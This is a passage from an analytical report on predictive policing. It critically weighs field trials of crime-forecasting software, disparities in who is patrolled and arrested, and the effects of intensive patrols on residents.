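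In the United States between 1992 and 2000, police learned of a larger share of violent crimes when the victims were Black or poor, although critics often assume these victims are the least likely to call the police. According to Hart and Rennison, police learned of 49% of violent crimes against Black victims and 42% of those against white victims. The rate was 48% for households with incomes below $7,500 and 37% for those with $75,000 or more. If a poor street and a rich one had the same amount of violence, the poor one would have had about 30% more reports. Police following a forecast based on those reports would then have sent too many patrols to the poor street, even without any bias in what they discovered themselves.

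These patterns can also reverse. In the 1990s, police heard about 45% of the violence against urban residents and 42% of the violence against suburban residents. From 2020 to 2023, the figures were 38% and 43%, although the bureau had changed its definition of urban areas in between. A department that used the old survey figures to correct its forecasts could now make them worse.

Researchers have begun to look for such problems in neural networks. Wu, Abrar and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the fairness of place-based crime prediction models*, examined whether deep learning models are equally accurate for different demographic groups and kinds of neighbourhood. An earlier thesis, Wu (2021), *Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data*, tested how data on people's movements affect the accuracy and fairness of short-term forecasts. Such audits are useful, but comparing accuracy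 between groups can't reveal differences in how often crimes are reported if police records are the only measure of crime. In Bogotá, a model that accurately forecast Usaquén's few reports would pass such a test.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a different check, in which a model learns from crime records which areas are similar and then looks for areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar ones. An unusual pattern may come from distrust of the police, difficulty in making a report, heavier patrolling, a station's way of classifying offences or a real difference in crime. The researchers caution that the difference in reporting is not an estimate of missing crime. An auditor could use it to decide which neighbourhoods to survey, but not to add unreported offences to the crime figures.

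### Do people stop calling after police violence?

If violent policing makes people stop calling the police, forecasts could fall in the places where police have behaved worst. In 2016 the sociologists Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk published evidence of such a drop in emergency calls in Milwaukee. After the public learned that police had beaten an unarmed Black man, residents became far less likely to report crime, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, as Akpinar and colleagues recount.

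Michael Zoorob disputed the result in 2020. He argued that it depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story broke, and that without this week calls did not fall by a statistically significant amount. He also found that calls were stable in the weeks around the story. Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion. Zoorob's objection is serious because an effect of outrage should be easiest to see soon after the news, not almost a year later. The Milwaukee case is therefore weak evidence that a single scandal reduces calls, and it does not test whether years of frequent stops reduce them.

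A drop in calls to the police matters most for a forecast when it is uneven across districts. Suppose the north and south of Millgate have the same number of burglaries, and residents report 50 a month in each. If reports fell by a fifth in both, the map would still show the two districts as equal. If they fell by a fifth only in the south, a commander who divides patrols in proportion to reports would cut the south's share from 50% to 44%. A commander who sends every spare car to the district with more reports would send none to the south.

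## Whether forecast-led patrols reduce crime or move it

Forecast-led patrols can fail because the software picks the wrong streets, or because officers go to the right streets and deter nobody. The number of crimes they prevent depends on both:

crimes prevented = crimes expected in the chosen places × share that patrols deter

In the example used to explain accuracy scores, the ten squares flagged by the software in Millgate had a total of two burglaries a week. Suppose ten squares chosen by an analyst would have 1.5, and patrols deter a fifth of burglaries wherever they go. Patrols would then prevent 0.4 burglaries a week in the software's squares and 0.3 in the analyst's. The difference is about five burglaries a year in a district with 520, where chance alone typically moves the yearly total by more than 20. Researchers comparing Millgate's burglary totals would need about 150 years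 of data on each method to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

There are quicker tests. To find out whether software picks better places than an analyst, researchers can compare predictions that nobody acts on. To find out whether patrols deter crime, they can compare patrolled hot spots with similar ones that get no extra patrols. Trials in four American cities each did some of this:

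| City | Forecasting method | Compared with | Extra patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Self-exciting model | Boxes picked by crime analysts | About 31 minutes per box per day |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Logistic regression | Maps of recent crime | About 250 officer-hours per district per month on average |
| Philadelphia, 2015–2016 | Gradient boosting (many decision trees) | Policing as usual | In two of three test groups, one car per district for eight hours a day |
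| Pittsburgh, 2017–2018 | Neural network and moving average | Forecast hot spots that police were not told about | 35.5 minutes per hot spot per day |

Pittsburgh is the only one of the four where a neural network directed patrols, and it chose only half of the places.

### Model against analyst in Los Angeles and Kent

In Kent, Mohler and colleagues tested only the accuracy of forecasts. On 58 days in early 2013, an analyst and the self-exciting model each picked 20 boxes per shift in two police divisions, and nobody sent officers to them. In Maidstone, the model's boxes contained 60 of 615 crimes and the analyst's contained 42. In Sevenoaks, the model's contained 39 of 576 and the analyst's 23. They ran a similar test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, scoring each method on the days when officers had the other method's map. There, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the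 analyst's 2.1%.

The trial is decent evidence that the software picked better places than these analysts did, but they may have been easy to beat, since none of them did significantly better than a simple map of the past seven days' crimes would have. The Southwest analyst followed recent incidents, so only 27% of the boxes stayed the same each day. Of the model's boxes, 97% were unchanged the next day and 62% were still there a month later. Much of the model's advantage may therefore have come from using a year of records instead of a week. A plain map of the past year's crimes might have done as well, but the trial did not include one.

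The patrol trial by Mohler and colleagues ran in three Los Angeles divisions for a total of 510 days. Each day, officers got either the model's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the boxes on model days and 552 on analyst days.

The researchers then estimated how crime across a whole division varied with patrol time. On model days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes, with a standard error of 0.43. At average patrol levels, that means 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 1% to 14%. On analyst days, the drop was 0.47 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of 0.51, so the true figure could easily be zero.

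The random draw determined which map officers got but not how long they patrolled. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with many burglaries. Days with more patrol would then have less crime even if the patrols deterred no one. The difference between the model's slope and the analyst's is also 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes with a standard error of about 0.67, which is well within chance.

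The 7.4% looks too large as well. In Southwest, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's crime when officers had no orders to patrol them and 3.9% when they did. Even if patrols had prevented every crime in those boxes, the division's total would have fallen by less than 5%. For a 7.4% fall, patrols would also have to prevent a lot of crime outside the boxes. That is possible, because a burglar who sees a patrol car may avoid the whole neighbourhood, but busy days seem at least as likely an explanation.

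The published counts allow a simpler comparison that makes full use of the random draw:

| Division | Days with model / analyst boxes | Crimes per day, model | Crimes per day, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 / 82 | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 8.38 | 8.43 |

In the three divisions combined, crime was about 1% lower on model days, with a range of roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show an advantage for the model, though a modest one is possible, particularly if one day's patrols still deterred burglars the next day. Because officers patrolled on both kinds of day, the comparison also doesn't measure whether the patrols deterred anyone.

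Five of the paper's seven authors had ties to PredPol. Other evidence on the product is even weaker. R Street reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose in the zones without it, but nothing suggests the zones were chosen at random. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general later found too little data to show that the software had reduced crime.

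### Two kinds of map in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared a forecast map with an ordinary hot spot map. They grouped six districts into matched pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to use the forecasts. The forecast map marked each block where a logistic regression predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. Officers in the forecast districts worked overtime on property crime in the marked blocks, while officers in the other districts worked overtime at clusters of recent crime. Because both groups worked overtime, the trial could test whether using forecasts reduced crime more than using a hot spot map, but not whether the patrols themselves reduced crime.

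In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), the research organisation RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only three districts in each group and the monthly crime counts were small and erratic.

Police also carried out only part of the programme. The hours officers worked on it in the forecast districts fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September because officers went on leave, fell ill or preferred other overtime. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics. In two districts under one command, officers stopped people for breaking local ordinances and asked them about property crime. In the third, they concentrated on drugs and truancy.

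In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under the same command was 35% lower than in their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. The forecasts may not explain it, because these districts also put in more than three-quarters of the hours and had their own tactics. RAND found the drop while exploring the data from a trial with no overall effect. In the last three months, crime in the forecast districts rose relative to the comparison districts, though not significantly.

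RAND also suggests that the forecasts may have added little to a conventional map. The predicted hot spots barely changed from month to month, so the analysts soon updated them no more than once a month. From the third month, they added recent crimes, emergency calls and police stops to the maps because officers wanted them, which left officers in the forecast districts using something fairly close to an ordinary crime map.

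### Marked and unmarked cars in Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied what officers should do once they have a forecast. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. Every day, the HunchLab software picked three squares per district, each about 150 metres wide. It used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last.

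Officers in three of the groups heard about the squares at roll call. Two of those groups also had a car to patrol the squares, a marked car in one group and an unmarked car in the other. The fourth group had no access to the software. The property crime phase lasted three months and ran in the daytime. A later phase on violent crime ran from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m., with a new random assignment.

| Police response | Property crime compared with control group | Violent crime compared with control group |
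|---|---|---|
| Roll call only | +11% | +56% |
| Roll call and marked car | −31% | +24% |
| Roll call and unmarked car | +13% | +4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The often-quoted 31% fall has a 95% range running from a 73% fall to a 78% rise, and Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that it represented about three crimes in three months. Chance explains quite well both the fall in property crime and the 24% higher violent crime in the districts with marked cars, whereas crediting the cars with the fall leaves the higher violent crime unexplained. The counts were small. In the five control districts, police recorded only 24 violent crimes in and around the forecast squares during the whole three-month phase.

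Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they did not set out to evaluate the software. The control districts had neither forecasts nor a dedicated car. If the marked cars did reduce property crime, they might have done the same without the forecasts. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fifth group in which a sergeant chose where a marked car patrolled.

### A neural network on patrol in Pittsburgh

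*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a better test of deterrence. Before the test began, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill compared ten forecasting methods on past data. A moving average that used a year of crime counts did best, followed by three neural networks, one of them convolutional. A basic self-exciting model came last.

The moving average kept selecting the same places, so the researchers trained the neural network to predict how far violent crime in a cell would exceed that cell's own average. The network had a single hidden layer with ten units and used counts of past crimes and emergency calls. Each week, the moving average selected 18 chronic hot spots and the network selected 18 temporary ones. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city and the chronic ones covered 1.8%.

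The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half. Each week, police received the hot spots for one half of every zone, and the following week they received those for the other half. The hot spots that police did not receive served as the comparison. These are the counts of homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults over 12 months, leaving out domestic incidents:

| Type of hot spot | Chosen by | Crimes without extra patrols | Crimes with extra patrols | Change |
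|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | Moving average | 80 | 61 | −24% |
| Temporary | Neural network | 15 | 10 | −33% |
| All | | 95 | 71 | −25% |

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report a highly significant reduction in crime, and their regression implies that it was between about 18% and 34%. That range is probably too narrow, because the regression appears to treat crime as equally variable in every cell. Most of the nearly 7,000 cells are quiet, so the regression understates the noise in the busy ones. The hot spot counts alone give a range from a 45% reduction to a 2% increase.

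A rough calculation also suggests that the true effect was somewhat below 25%. Officers visited each hot spot 12.9 times a week, for about 19 minutes each time. The researchers say that deterrence typically lasts only an hour or two after a patrol leaves. Even if no crime happened during a visit or for two hours afterwards, those periods would add up to only about 18% of the week. Still, of the four trials, this one provides the best evidence that short patrols at forecast locations deter crime.

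The result is much weaker evidence about the neural network. A split at least as uneven as 15 and 10 would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The network found places with about four times as much violent crime as the average cell, but the chronic hot spots had about 20 times as much. Without extra patrols, a temporary hot spot averaged one violent crime every 62 weeks. The network was meant to spread patrols more widely, and it did so by sending half of them to places with much less crime to prevent. The researchers did not test whether an analyst would have found better temporary hot spots.

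Foot patrols were associated with fewer violent crimes, but car patrols were not. But officers chose whether to walk, so something else about the places or times they chose to walk could explain the difference.

### What ordinary hot spot patrols achieve

Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review by the criminologist Anthony Braga and others, in which 80% of hot spot programmes reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. That percentage doesn't show how large the reductions were, and programmes that failed may be less likely to be published. The 2019 update of the review found that the average effect was small but statistically significant, and that nearby streets tended to benefit.

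Many of these programmes used far more police time than the forecast trials did. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, officers walked 60 hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23% lower than in the control areas. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd aimed for three hours of patrol a day. Two hours of foot patrol per shift in Dayton, Ohio, produced no significant fall in violent crime. A department that patrols each forecast box for half an hour a day can't assume it will see the 23% difference found in Philadelphia.

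A much larger experiment in Bogotá, which doubled patrols on hundreds of high-crime streets for eight months, was less encouraging. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found modest and uncertain effects on those streets, and signs that property crime had moved to others nearby. Their results made a large fall in total crime unlikely. There was only suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell across the city. This difference makes sense because a thief can avoid a patrol by choosing another street, whereas a fight that officers prevent may not happen elsewhere.

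### Why displaced crime is hard to find

Most trials are too small to detect the kind of movement seen in Bogotá. In Millgate, the top ten squares have about 104 burglaries a year and the other 390 squares have 416. If patrols cut burglary in the top ten by a fifth, or about 21 burglaries a year, and all of these moved evenly across the other squares, each of those squares would get one extra burglary about every 19 years.

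The total outside the top ten rises from 416 to 437. But the difference between these two yearly totals has a standard error of about 29 (the square root of their sum), so a rise of 21 looks like ordinary variation. An evaluator could truthfully report a 20% fall in the patrolled squares and no significant displacement, even though the patrols had prevented no burglaries.

The Pittsburgh figures make it unlikely that all 24 violent crimes missing from the patrolled hot spots moved to neighboring cells, but they can't show whether crime moved farther away. Police recorded 149 violent crimes in the cells next to patrolled hot spots and 163 in those next to unpatrolled ones. If all 24 had moved next door, the first count would have been about 187. Fitzpatrick and colleagues treat the lower count as weak evidence that the benefits spread, but a difference of 14 could also be due to chance. The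 rest of the city had around 1,000 violent crimes that year, so an increase of 24 there would not have been detectable.

Mohler and colleagues counted crime over a whole division, so their total would still include a burglary that had moved three streets away. But the count would not have revealed displacement if the burglar had waited until the next day, and that delay could have made the patrols look effective.

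Ratcliffe and colleagues checked whether crime moved to a later time. They estimated that 40% fewer of the eight-hour periods after a marked car's shift had any property crime than in the control districts, which would mean the benefit outlasted the patrol, but this result was not statistically significant. In the violent crime phase, crime after the shift was higher in all three test groups, by up to 70%, but from a base of about one crime per district every six weeks.

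In a 2019 study cited by Ratcliffe and colleagues, Summers and Rossmo asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. Most of them (63%) would have waited or gone somewhere else to commit the crime, while 23% would have committed none that day. The question was hypothetical, and a burglar who plans to come back later may find someone home. Still, the answers make it hard to believe that displacement is negligible just because small trials fail to detect it.

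Patrols can also leave other places less protected. Philadelphia took its marked cars from ordinary patrol duty and its unmarked cars from units such as drug squads. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere and affected crime there.

### Recorded crime as the measure of success

All four trials measured success by recorded crime, which patrols can change without changing how much crime occurs. Suppose patrols prevent ten of every 100 burglaries in Millgate and also make victims more willing to call, raising the reporting rate from 42% to 46%. Police would have recorded 42 burglaries without the patrols, and with them they record 46% of 90, or about 41, so an evaluator would see almost no effect. If patrols made victims less willing to call, the evaluator would overstate the reduction in burglary.

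Incidents that officers discover themselves are less of a concern in these trials because they counted burglary, theft and serious violence. Successful patrols could look harmful in a trial that counted drug offences.

Errors in timing matter more when a forecast covers only a few hours. The Philadelphia researchers had to use the time each crime was reported. If a thief took a car at three in the morning and its owner phoned at nine, the theft counted as happening during a patrol that had started at eight. This would tend to hide a real effect on property crime, because victims often discover a theft hours later.

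Hospital records can provide a check. At the National Academies workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a systematic review that screened 161 studies of place-based forecasts. Only six fell into the two categories with the strongest evidence, and the Los Angeles trial is not among them. In one of the six, by Florence and colleagues (2011), police used health service records to help decide where to deploy. Hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five per 100,000 people, and rose from five to eight in the comparison group.

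By contrast, woundings in the same study's police records rose from 54 to 82 per 100,000 where police used the health data, and from 54 to 114 in the comparison group. In both sources, the area with the programme did better than the comparison group. But an evaluator who had only the police figures for the programme area would have concluded that violence there had risen by about half.

Lee concluded that forecasts can help police reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to offset the concerns about them. That seems about right, though the six studies cover very different things. One dealt with traffic crashes, and in another police combined patrols with changes to the surroundings.

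### Whether officers go where the forecast sends them

A forecast can't deter anyone if officers ignore it, as they mostly did in Plainfield. Researchers have got much better compliance in trials, but it is still uneven. In Los Angeles, some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the boxes during the trial and others less than 1,000. Pittsburgh's officers delivered 79% of the planned patrol time and 62% of the planned visits. They also visited the comparison hot spots about twice a week without prompting from the software, so they were already choosing some of the same places on their own judgement.

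Philadelphia's cars had no tracking devices, so the researchers rode along on 101 shifts. At least half of the cars were patrolling the forecast areas for only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Each forecast square was little bigger than a city block, and one-way streets forced officers to drive around it, so they could hardly stay inside. If they made an arrest, the district sometimes had nobody to replace them for the rest of the shift.

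Officers can also get bored of going to the same squares. HunchLab's makers had heard this from another city, so in Philadelphia they added a little randomness to the choice of squares. This made the forecasts less accurate, because the best predictions tend to be the most repetitive.

Allen's (2026) thesis, *To police the future, from data to deployment*, is about how police organisations put predictions into use. It draws on 11 interviews with police staff and academics in England, 26 earlier studies of police organisations, and 76 meeting records of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee from 2019 to 2025. Allen argues the whole process is "inherently fragile". The American trials fit that description, since a few people on leave were enough to interrupt the patrols in Shreveport, as was a broken-down car in Philadelphia.

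When officers miss some of the planned visits, the measured fall in crime understates how much patrols deter burglars. If officers make only half of the visits and crime falls by 5%, full compliance might have brought it down by 10%. A police chief deciding whether to buy forecasting software should still want the result that includes missed visits, because her own officers will miss some too.

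## Who is watched, stopped and arrested

Officers who follow a forecast to a street may deter a burglar, but they may also stop people who have done nothing wrong. A patrol rule has a disparate impact if it places a heavier burden on a group it never mentions. Whether a rule has this effect can depend on what is compared, and two sensible comparisons can give opposite answers.

### Patrols per resident or patrols per crime

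Suppose a police commander has 200 patrol hours to divide between the north and south of Millgate. The north has 12,000 residents and 16 recorded burglaries a month, while the south has 8,000 residents and 24 recorded burglaries.

| Rule | Hours, north / south | Hours per 1,000 residents, north / south | Hours per recorded burglary, north / south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per recorded burglary | 80 / 120 | 6.7 / 15 | 5 / 5 |
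| Equal per resident | 120 / 80 | 10 / 10 | 7.5 / 3.3 |

No division of the hours is equal on both measures, because the south has 2.25 times as many burglaries per resident. If 4,800 of Millgate's 6,000 Black residents live in the south, the burglary rule would give Black residents an average of 13.3 patrol hours per 1,000 people and all other residents an average of 8.6. Black residents would get about 56% more patrol time, even though the rule does not use race.

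People in the south might welcome the extra patrols or resent them. If patrols are a protection, they should be allocated by risk, and the resident rule gives the south too few. If patrols are a burden, the burglary rule is unfair, because an innocent man in the south has the same claim to be left alone as one in the north. The Baltimore simulation scored its three methods on both kinds of fairness measure.

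Real patrols both protect people and expose them to stops, and the balance depends on what officers do. A commander could shift it towards protection without changing the forecast, by telling officers to park where people can see them and to stop nobody without good reason. The balance is a question of fairness even if nobody involved is prejudiced. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the usual focus on racial bias has overshadowed other moral considerations.

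### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual forecasts across many American cities. PredPol had left the forecasts in an online storage area that needed no password and was linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. Gizmodo's journalists downloaded the data in June 2020 and again in January 2021, obtaining 7.8 million forecasts for 70 customers, including an oil field in Venezuela. The analysis covered only American police agencies with at least six months of data, which left more than 5.9 million forecasts for 38 cities and counties.

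The journalists counted the forecasts in each *block group*, a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% of block groups with the population of the whole jurisdiction:

| Group | Places, out of 38, where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Average change in its share there | Median correlation with number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
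| Black residents | 25 | +28% | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | +16% | 0.14 |
| White residents | 8 | −17% | −0.26 |
| Households under $45,000 a year | 27 | +18% | 0.27 |
| Households over $200,000 a year | 8 | −26% | −0.21 |

The counts are minimums, because census estimates for such small areas are imprecise. If forecasts had nothing to do with ethnicity, each group would be over-represented in about 19 places. The Latino figure is close to that, but the white figure is far below it. The clearest ethnic pattern is that the software sent few patrols to white neighbourhoods. The correlations are weak (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), and the one for low income is as strong as any for ethnicity. The analysis doesn't separate income from ethnicity, so it can't show whether a poor white area would have got as many forecasts as a poor Black one.

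Block groups are much bigger than PredPol's boxes, so comparing block groups may hide some of the targeting. The Markup looked at individual blocks within 46 mostly white block groups with stable populations. In 36 of those block groups, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents. In one part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every forecast in a majority-white block group fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. The overall pattern didn't hold in about ten jurisdictions, though. Many forecasts in Farmers Branch, Texas, were for car parks and shops in well-off white areas, where the people police would meet might not live nearby.

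PredPol's software often forecast crime in public housing. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, it forecast 3,276 assaults in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. Most of the others were for outstanding warrants or drug possession. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat forecasts. In some cities, such as Elgin, Illinois, a tenant can also lose her home because of contact with the police, even if only her guest was in trouble.

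The journalists also asked for arrest records, which 11 departments supplied. In all 11, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, but arrest rates there were about the same on days with and without a forecast. The forecasts therefore pointed to places where police were already making arrests, and there was no sign that they caused more arrests. Many officers may have ignored the forecasts. None of the 13 agencies that replied to questions could name an arrest that had resulted from a forecast.

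PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said some of it consisted of "zombie reports" that the company had generated for testing after customers left. The journalists had already removed forecasts dated outside the period when each department used the product. On ethnicity, MacDonald said that the software held no demographic data and that any extra boxes arose because "people who lived in those locations were reporting crimes at a higher rate".

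The two rows of the Millgate table illustrate this dispute. The Markup compared forecasts with the resident population, while MacDonald defended them by pointing to reported crime. Both could be right, but neither tested the other's claim, since The Markup did not compare the forecasts with local crime rates and MacDonald gave no figures. His defence also fails where the reports did not come from victims, as with drug offences. PredPol advised customers not to forecast these offences, yet it made nearly 9,600 forecasts of them for Piscataway, New Jersey. His first point does not apply to every neural network, because some, like the one Albors Zumel and colleagues tested, use data on race.

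### Arrests on model days and analyst days

The Los Angeles trial let researchers test whether a forecast changes whom police arrest, because officers were randomly given the self-exciting model's boxes on some days and an analyst's on others. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted the arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result.

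These are the totals for the three divisions, limited to Black, Latino and white people and adjusted for the number of days:

| | Analyst days | Model days |
|---|---|---|
| **All arrests** | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white | 41.0% / 45.2% / 13.8% | 40.6% / 46.0% / 13.4% |
| **Arrests inside the boxes** | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white | 48.5% / 39.6% / 11.8% | 55.8% / 34.4% / 9.8% |

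The ethnic shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. This is evidence against a large change in who gets arrested, but the test was not sensitive. About 94% of arrests on model days were outside the boxes. Even if all 157 extra arrests inside the boxes had been of Black people, and arrests elsewhere had been as usual, the Black share for the divisions would have risen by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. The counts inside the boxes were small, with arrests of Black people rising from 82 to 182 and arrests of white people from 20 to 32.

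Arrests may have doubled in the boxes simply because the model picked places with more crime. To account for this, Brantingham and colleagues divided arrests by recorded crimes. This rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. The correction is sound for burglary but works less well for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, because the same event adds both a recorded crime and an arrest. Their crime count included all types of offence.

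A finding of no difference also can't show that either map was fair. Suppose officers in a division arrest Black people twice as often as their conduct justifies. They will probably do so whether they use the model's map or the analyst's, so the comparison will show no difference. The trial had no days without a map, and even those wouldn't have shown what fair arrests would look like. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses "do not provide any guidance on whether arrests are themselves systemically biased". Elsewhere they conclude that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests", which is true only if it means that the model added no bias they could detect.

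Most people the police stop are not arrested. The department had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and 1.6% of them led to an arrest. The researchers had no data from the trial on the rest. Brantingham and colleagues think it improbable that stops rose while arrests stayed level, but a forecast map could plausibly lead to more stops without an arrest. They limit their conclusion to forecasts of burglary and car crime, and say that "pessimism may be warranted" if police forecast offences where officers have more discretion.

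### What changes when officers receive the box

Jabri compared boxes that officers received with similar ones they did not, which can show how a place changes when officers learn that it is on the map. The Los Angeles trial could not show this. Recorded serious crime fell by 30% inside the boxes and by 19% in a wider area that included the eight neighbouring squares, so burglars and robbers had apparently not just moved to those squares.

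The study, a draft from March 2023, then looks at arrests by race. For each group, Jabri divides the change in arrests by the number that would have happened anyway. If patrols affected everyone alike, arrests of Black and white people would change by the same percentage. The table gives arrests for every 10,000 times the software flagged a box:

| Arrests for | White people, without / with patrol orders | Black people, without / with patrol orders | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
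|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the box | 4.1 / 0.8 (−82%) | 9.9 / 9.1 (−8%) | 8.5% |
| Serious violence, box and neighbours | 9.4 / 3.0 (−68%) | 19.5 / 24.2 (+24%) | 1.9% |
| Serious property crime, in the box | 5.5 / 0 (−100%) | 12.7 / 3.8 (−70%) | 64% |

For violent crime, the racial gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The change in arrests of Black people was too small to distinguish from zero in either area. For property crime, arrests seem to have fallen for both groups, with no clear difference between them. For traffic incidents, where officers have the most discretion, arrests of Black people appear to have risen, and the gap with white people was just statistically significant (4.7%). Results for Hispanic people were too imprecise to interpret.

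Jabri reads this as a trade-off between preventing crime and racial equity. The evidence for the effect on crime is stronger than the evidence for the effect on equity. A district had 24 boxes on each day shift, or about 4,400 in the six months before the change. At the rates in the table, police arrested about four Black people per district for serious violence in those boxes, and one white person for every three districts, so a few arrests could change the equity result. In Southwest Los Angeles, too, arrests of white people fell by a third on model days while arrests of Black people fell by 4%. This difference is suggestive, but it was the most striking of nine such comparisons and may be due to chance.

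Even if the gap is real, it could arise because officers in a marked box treat Black suspects more harshly or because the patrols deter white offenders more. Only the first is discrimination by officers, and arrest counts can't distinguish the two. The study also has no data on people officers stopped but did not arrest.

Jabri used a neural network only to reconstruct PredPol's risk scores, to compare boxes just above the cut-off with boxes just below it. In that comparison, serious crime was also lower in the patrolled boxes. No neural network chose the patrols in any of these three studies.

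### What heavy patrol does to residents

Arrest is the most visible harm from intensive patrol, but not the only one. The best evidence on the other harms comes from police surges in New York that used no forecasting software, so it shows the effects intensive patrol can have but doesn't measure PredPol's.

From January 2004, New York's police sent about 1,500 recent police academy graduates to high-crime areas called impact zones, with orders to police minor offences strictly and stop pedestrians often. Commanders added, moved or removed zones about every six months until 2012. To isolate the zones' effect on schoolchildren, Legewie and Fagan (2018), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, compared the change in test scores when an area became a zone with the change over the same period in areas that were zones at other times. The data covered more than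 285,000 Black and Latino students aged 9 to 15.

A year in a police surge zone lowered 15-year-old Black boys' English scores by 0.15 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between Black and white students. The effect was near zero at ages 9 and 10, grew with age, and faded over the two years after a zone closed. Legewie and Fagan found no clear effect on Black girls or Latino students. Scores had not been falling before the police arrived, and the effect was largest in the group that police stopped most, which makes the surge a more likely cause than local crime. School attendance also dropped, perhaps because students were avoiding officials of every kind.

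At some point during the programme, 18.3% of Black students in the city's elementary and middle schools lived in a zone, compared with 14.6% of Latino students and 0.7% of white students.

Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa found that New York City's stop-and-frisk policy caused more Black students to drop out of school, according to Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020). In a separate paper, they found that the rate of stops had no effect on felony crime.

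These surges involved far more policing than half an hour of daily patrol in a forecast box. In the zones, stops and low-level arrests rose by around 30% and stayed high for months or years. A force could come close to that increase if it sent officers to the same few boxes every shift and told them to stop people, but probably not if it just parked a marked car there.

Evidence on health is weaker. Legewie and Fagan had no medical data, and many of the studies they cite link police stops to anxiety and stress but surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the stops were the cause. On trust, *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which hot spot patrols improved safety but did not make residents feel safer or think better of the police.

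### Too little protection in the same places

Residents whom police stop too often can also get too little protection. When officers arrived in the impact zones, violent crime went from almost 10% above the level in comparison areas to about 5% below it. Legewie and Fagan also found that most groups of students, including girls, scored lower after a month with more violence near their homes. Withdrawing patrols to spare teenage boys the stops might therefore harm other children, and possibly the same boys, if violence rose again.

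Chalfin and colleagues estimated how additional police officers affected homicides and arrests in 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018. Cities often hire police because crime is rising, which can make police appear to have no effect on crime or even to increase it. One of the study's two methods avoids this problem by using federal hiring grants, which added officers for reasons largely unrelated to local crime. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, and the per-capita benefit was twice as large for Black victims as for white victims. Each additional officer also made 7 to 22 more low-level arrests, mainly for alcohol offences and drug possession, and this increase was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people as for white people. Arrests for serious crimes fell, with the largest decline among Black suspects.

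Together, those ranges imply between 70 and 370 extra low-level arrests for each life saved. Nothing in the study suggests that the arrests themselves saved lives, and a visible officer may deter a shooting without charging anyone with drinking in the street. Many people would accept the extra arrests if they were unavoidable.

The benefits of hiring police may also be smallest where people need them most. In an earlier version of the study, Chalfin and colleagues reported that cities with large Black populations did not benefit equally from hiring police. The University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed* describes the result as more low-level arrests without an equal improvement in safety. This finding fits the complaint that police are always around but don't keep anyone safe, but it deserves less weight than the national averages because the abstract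 of the 2022 version omits it.

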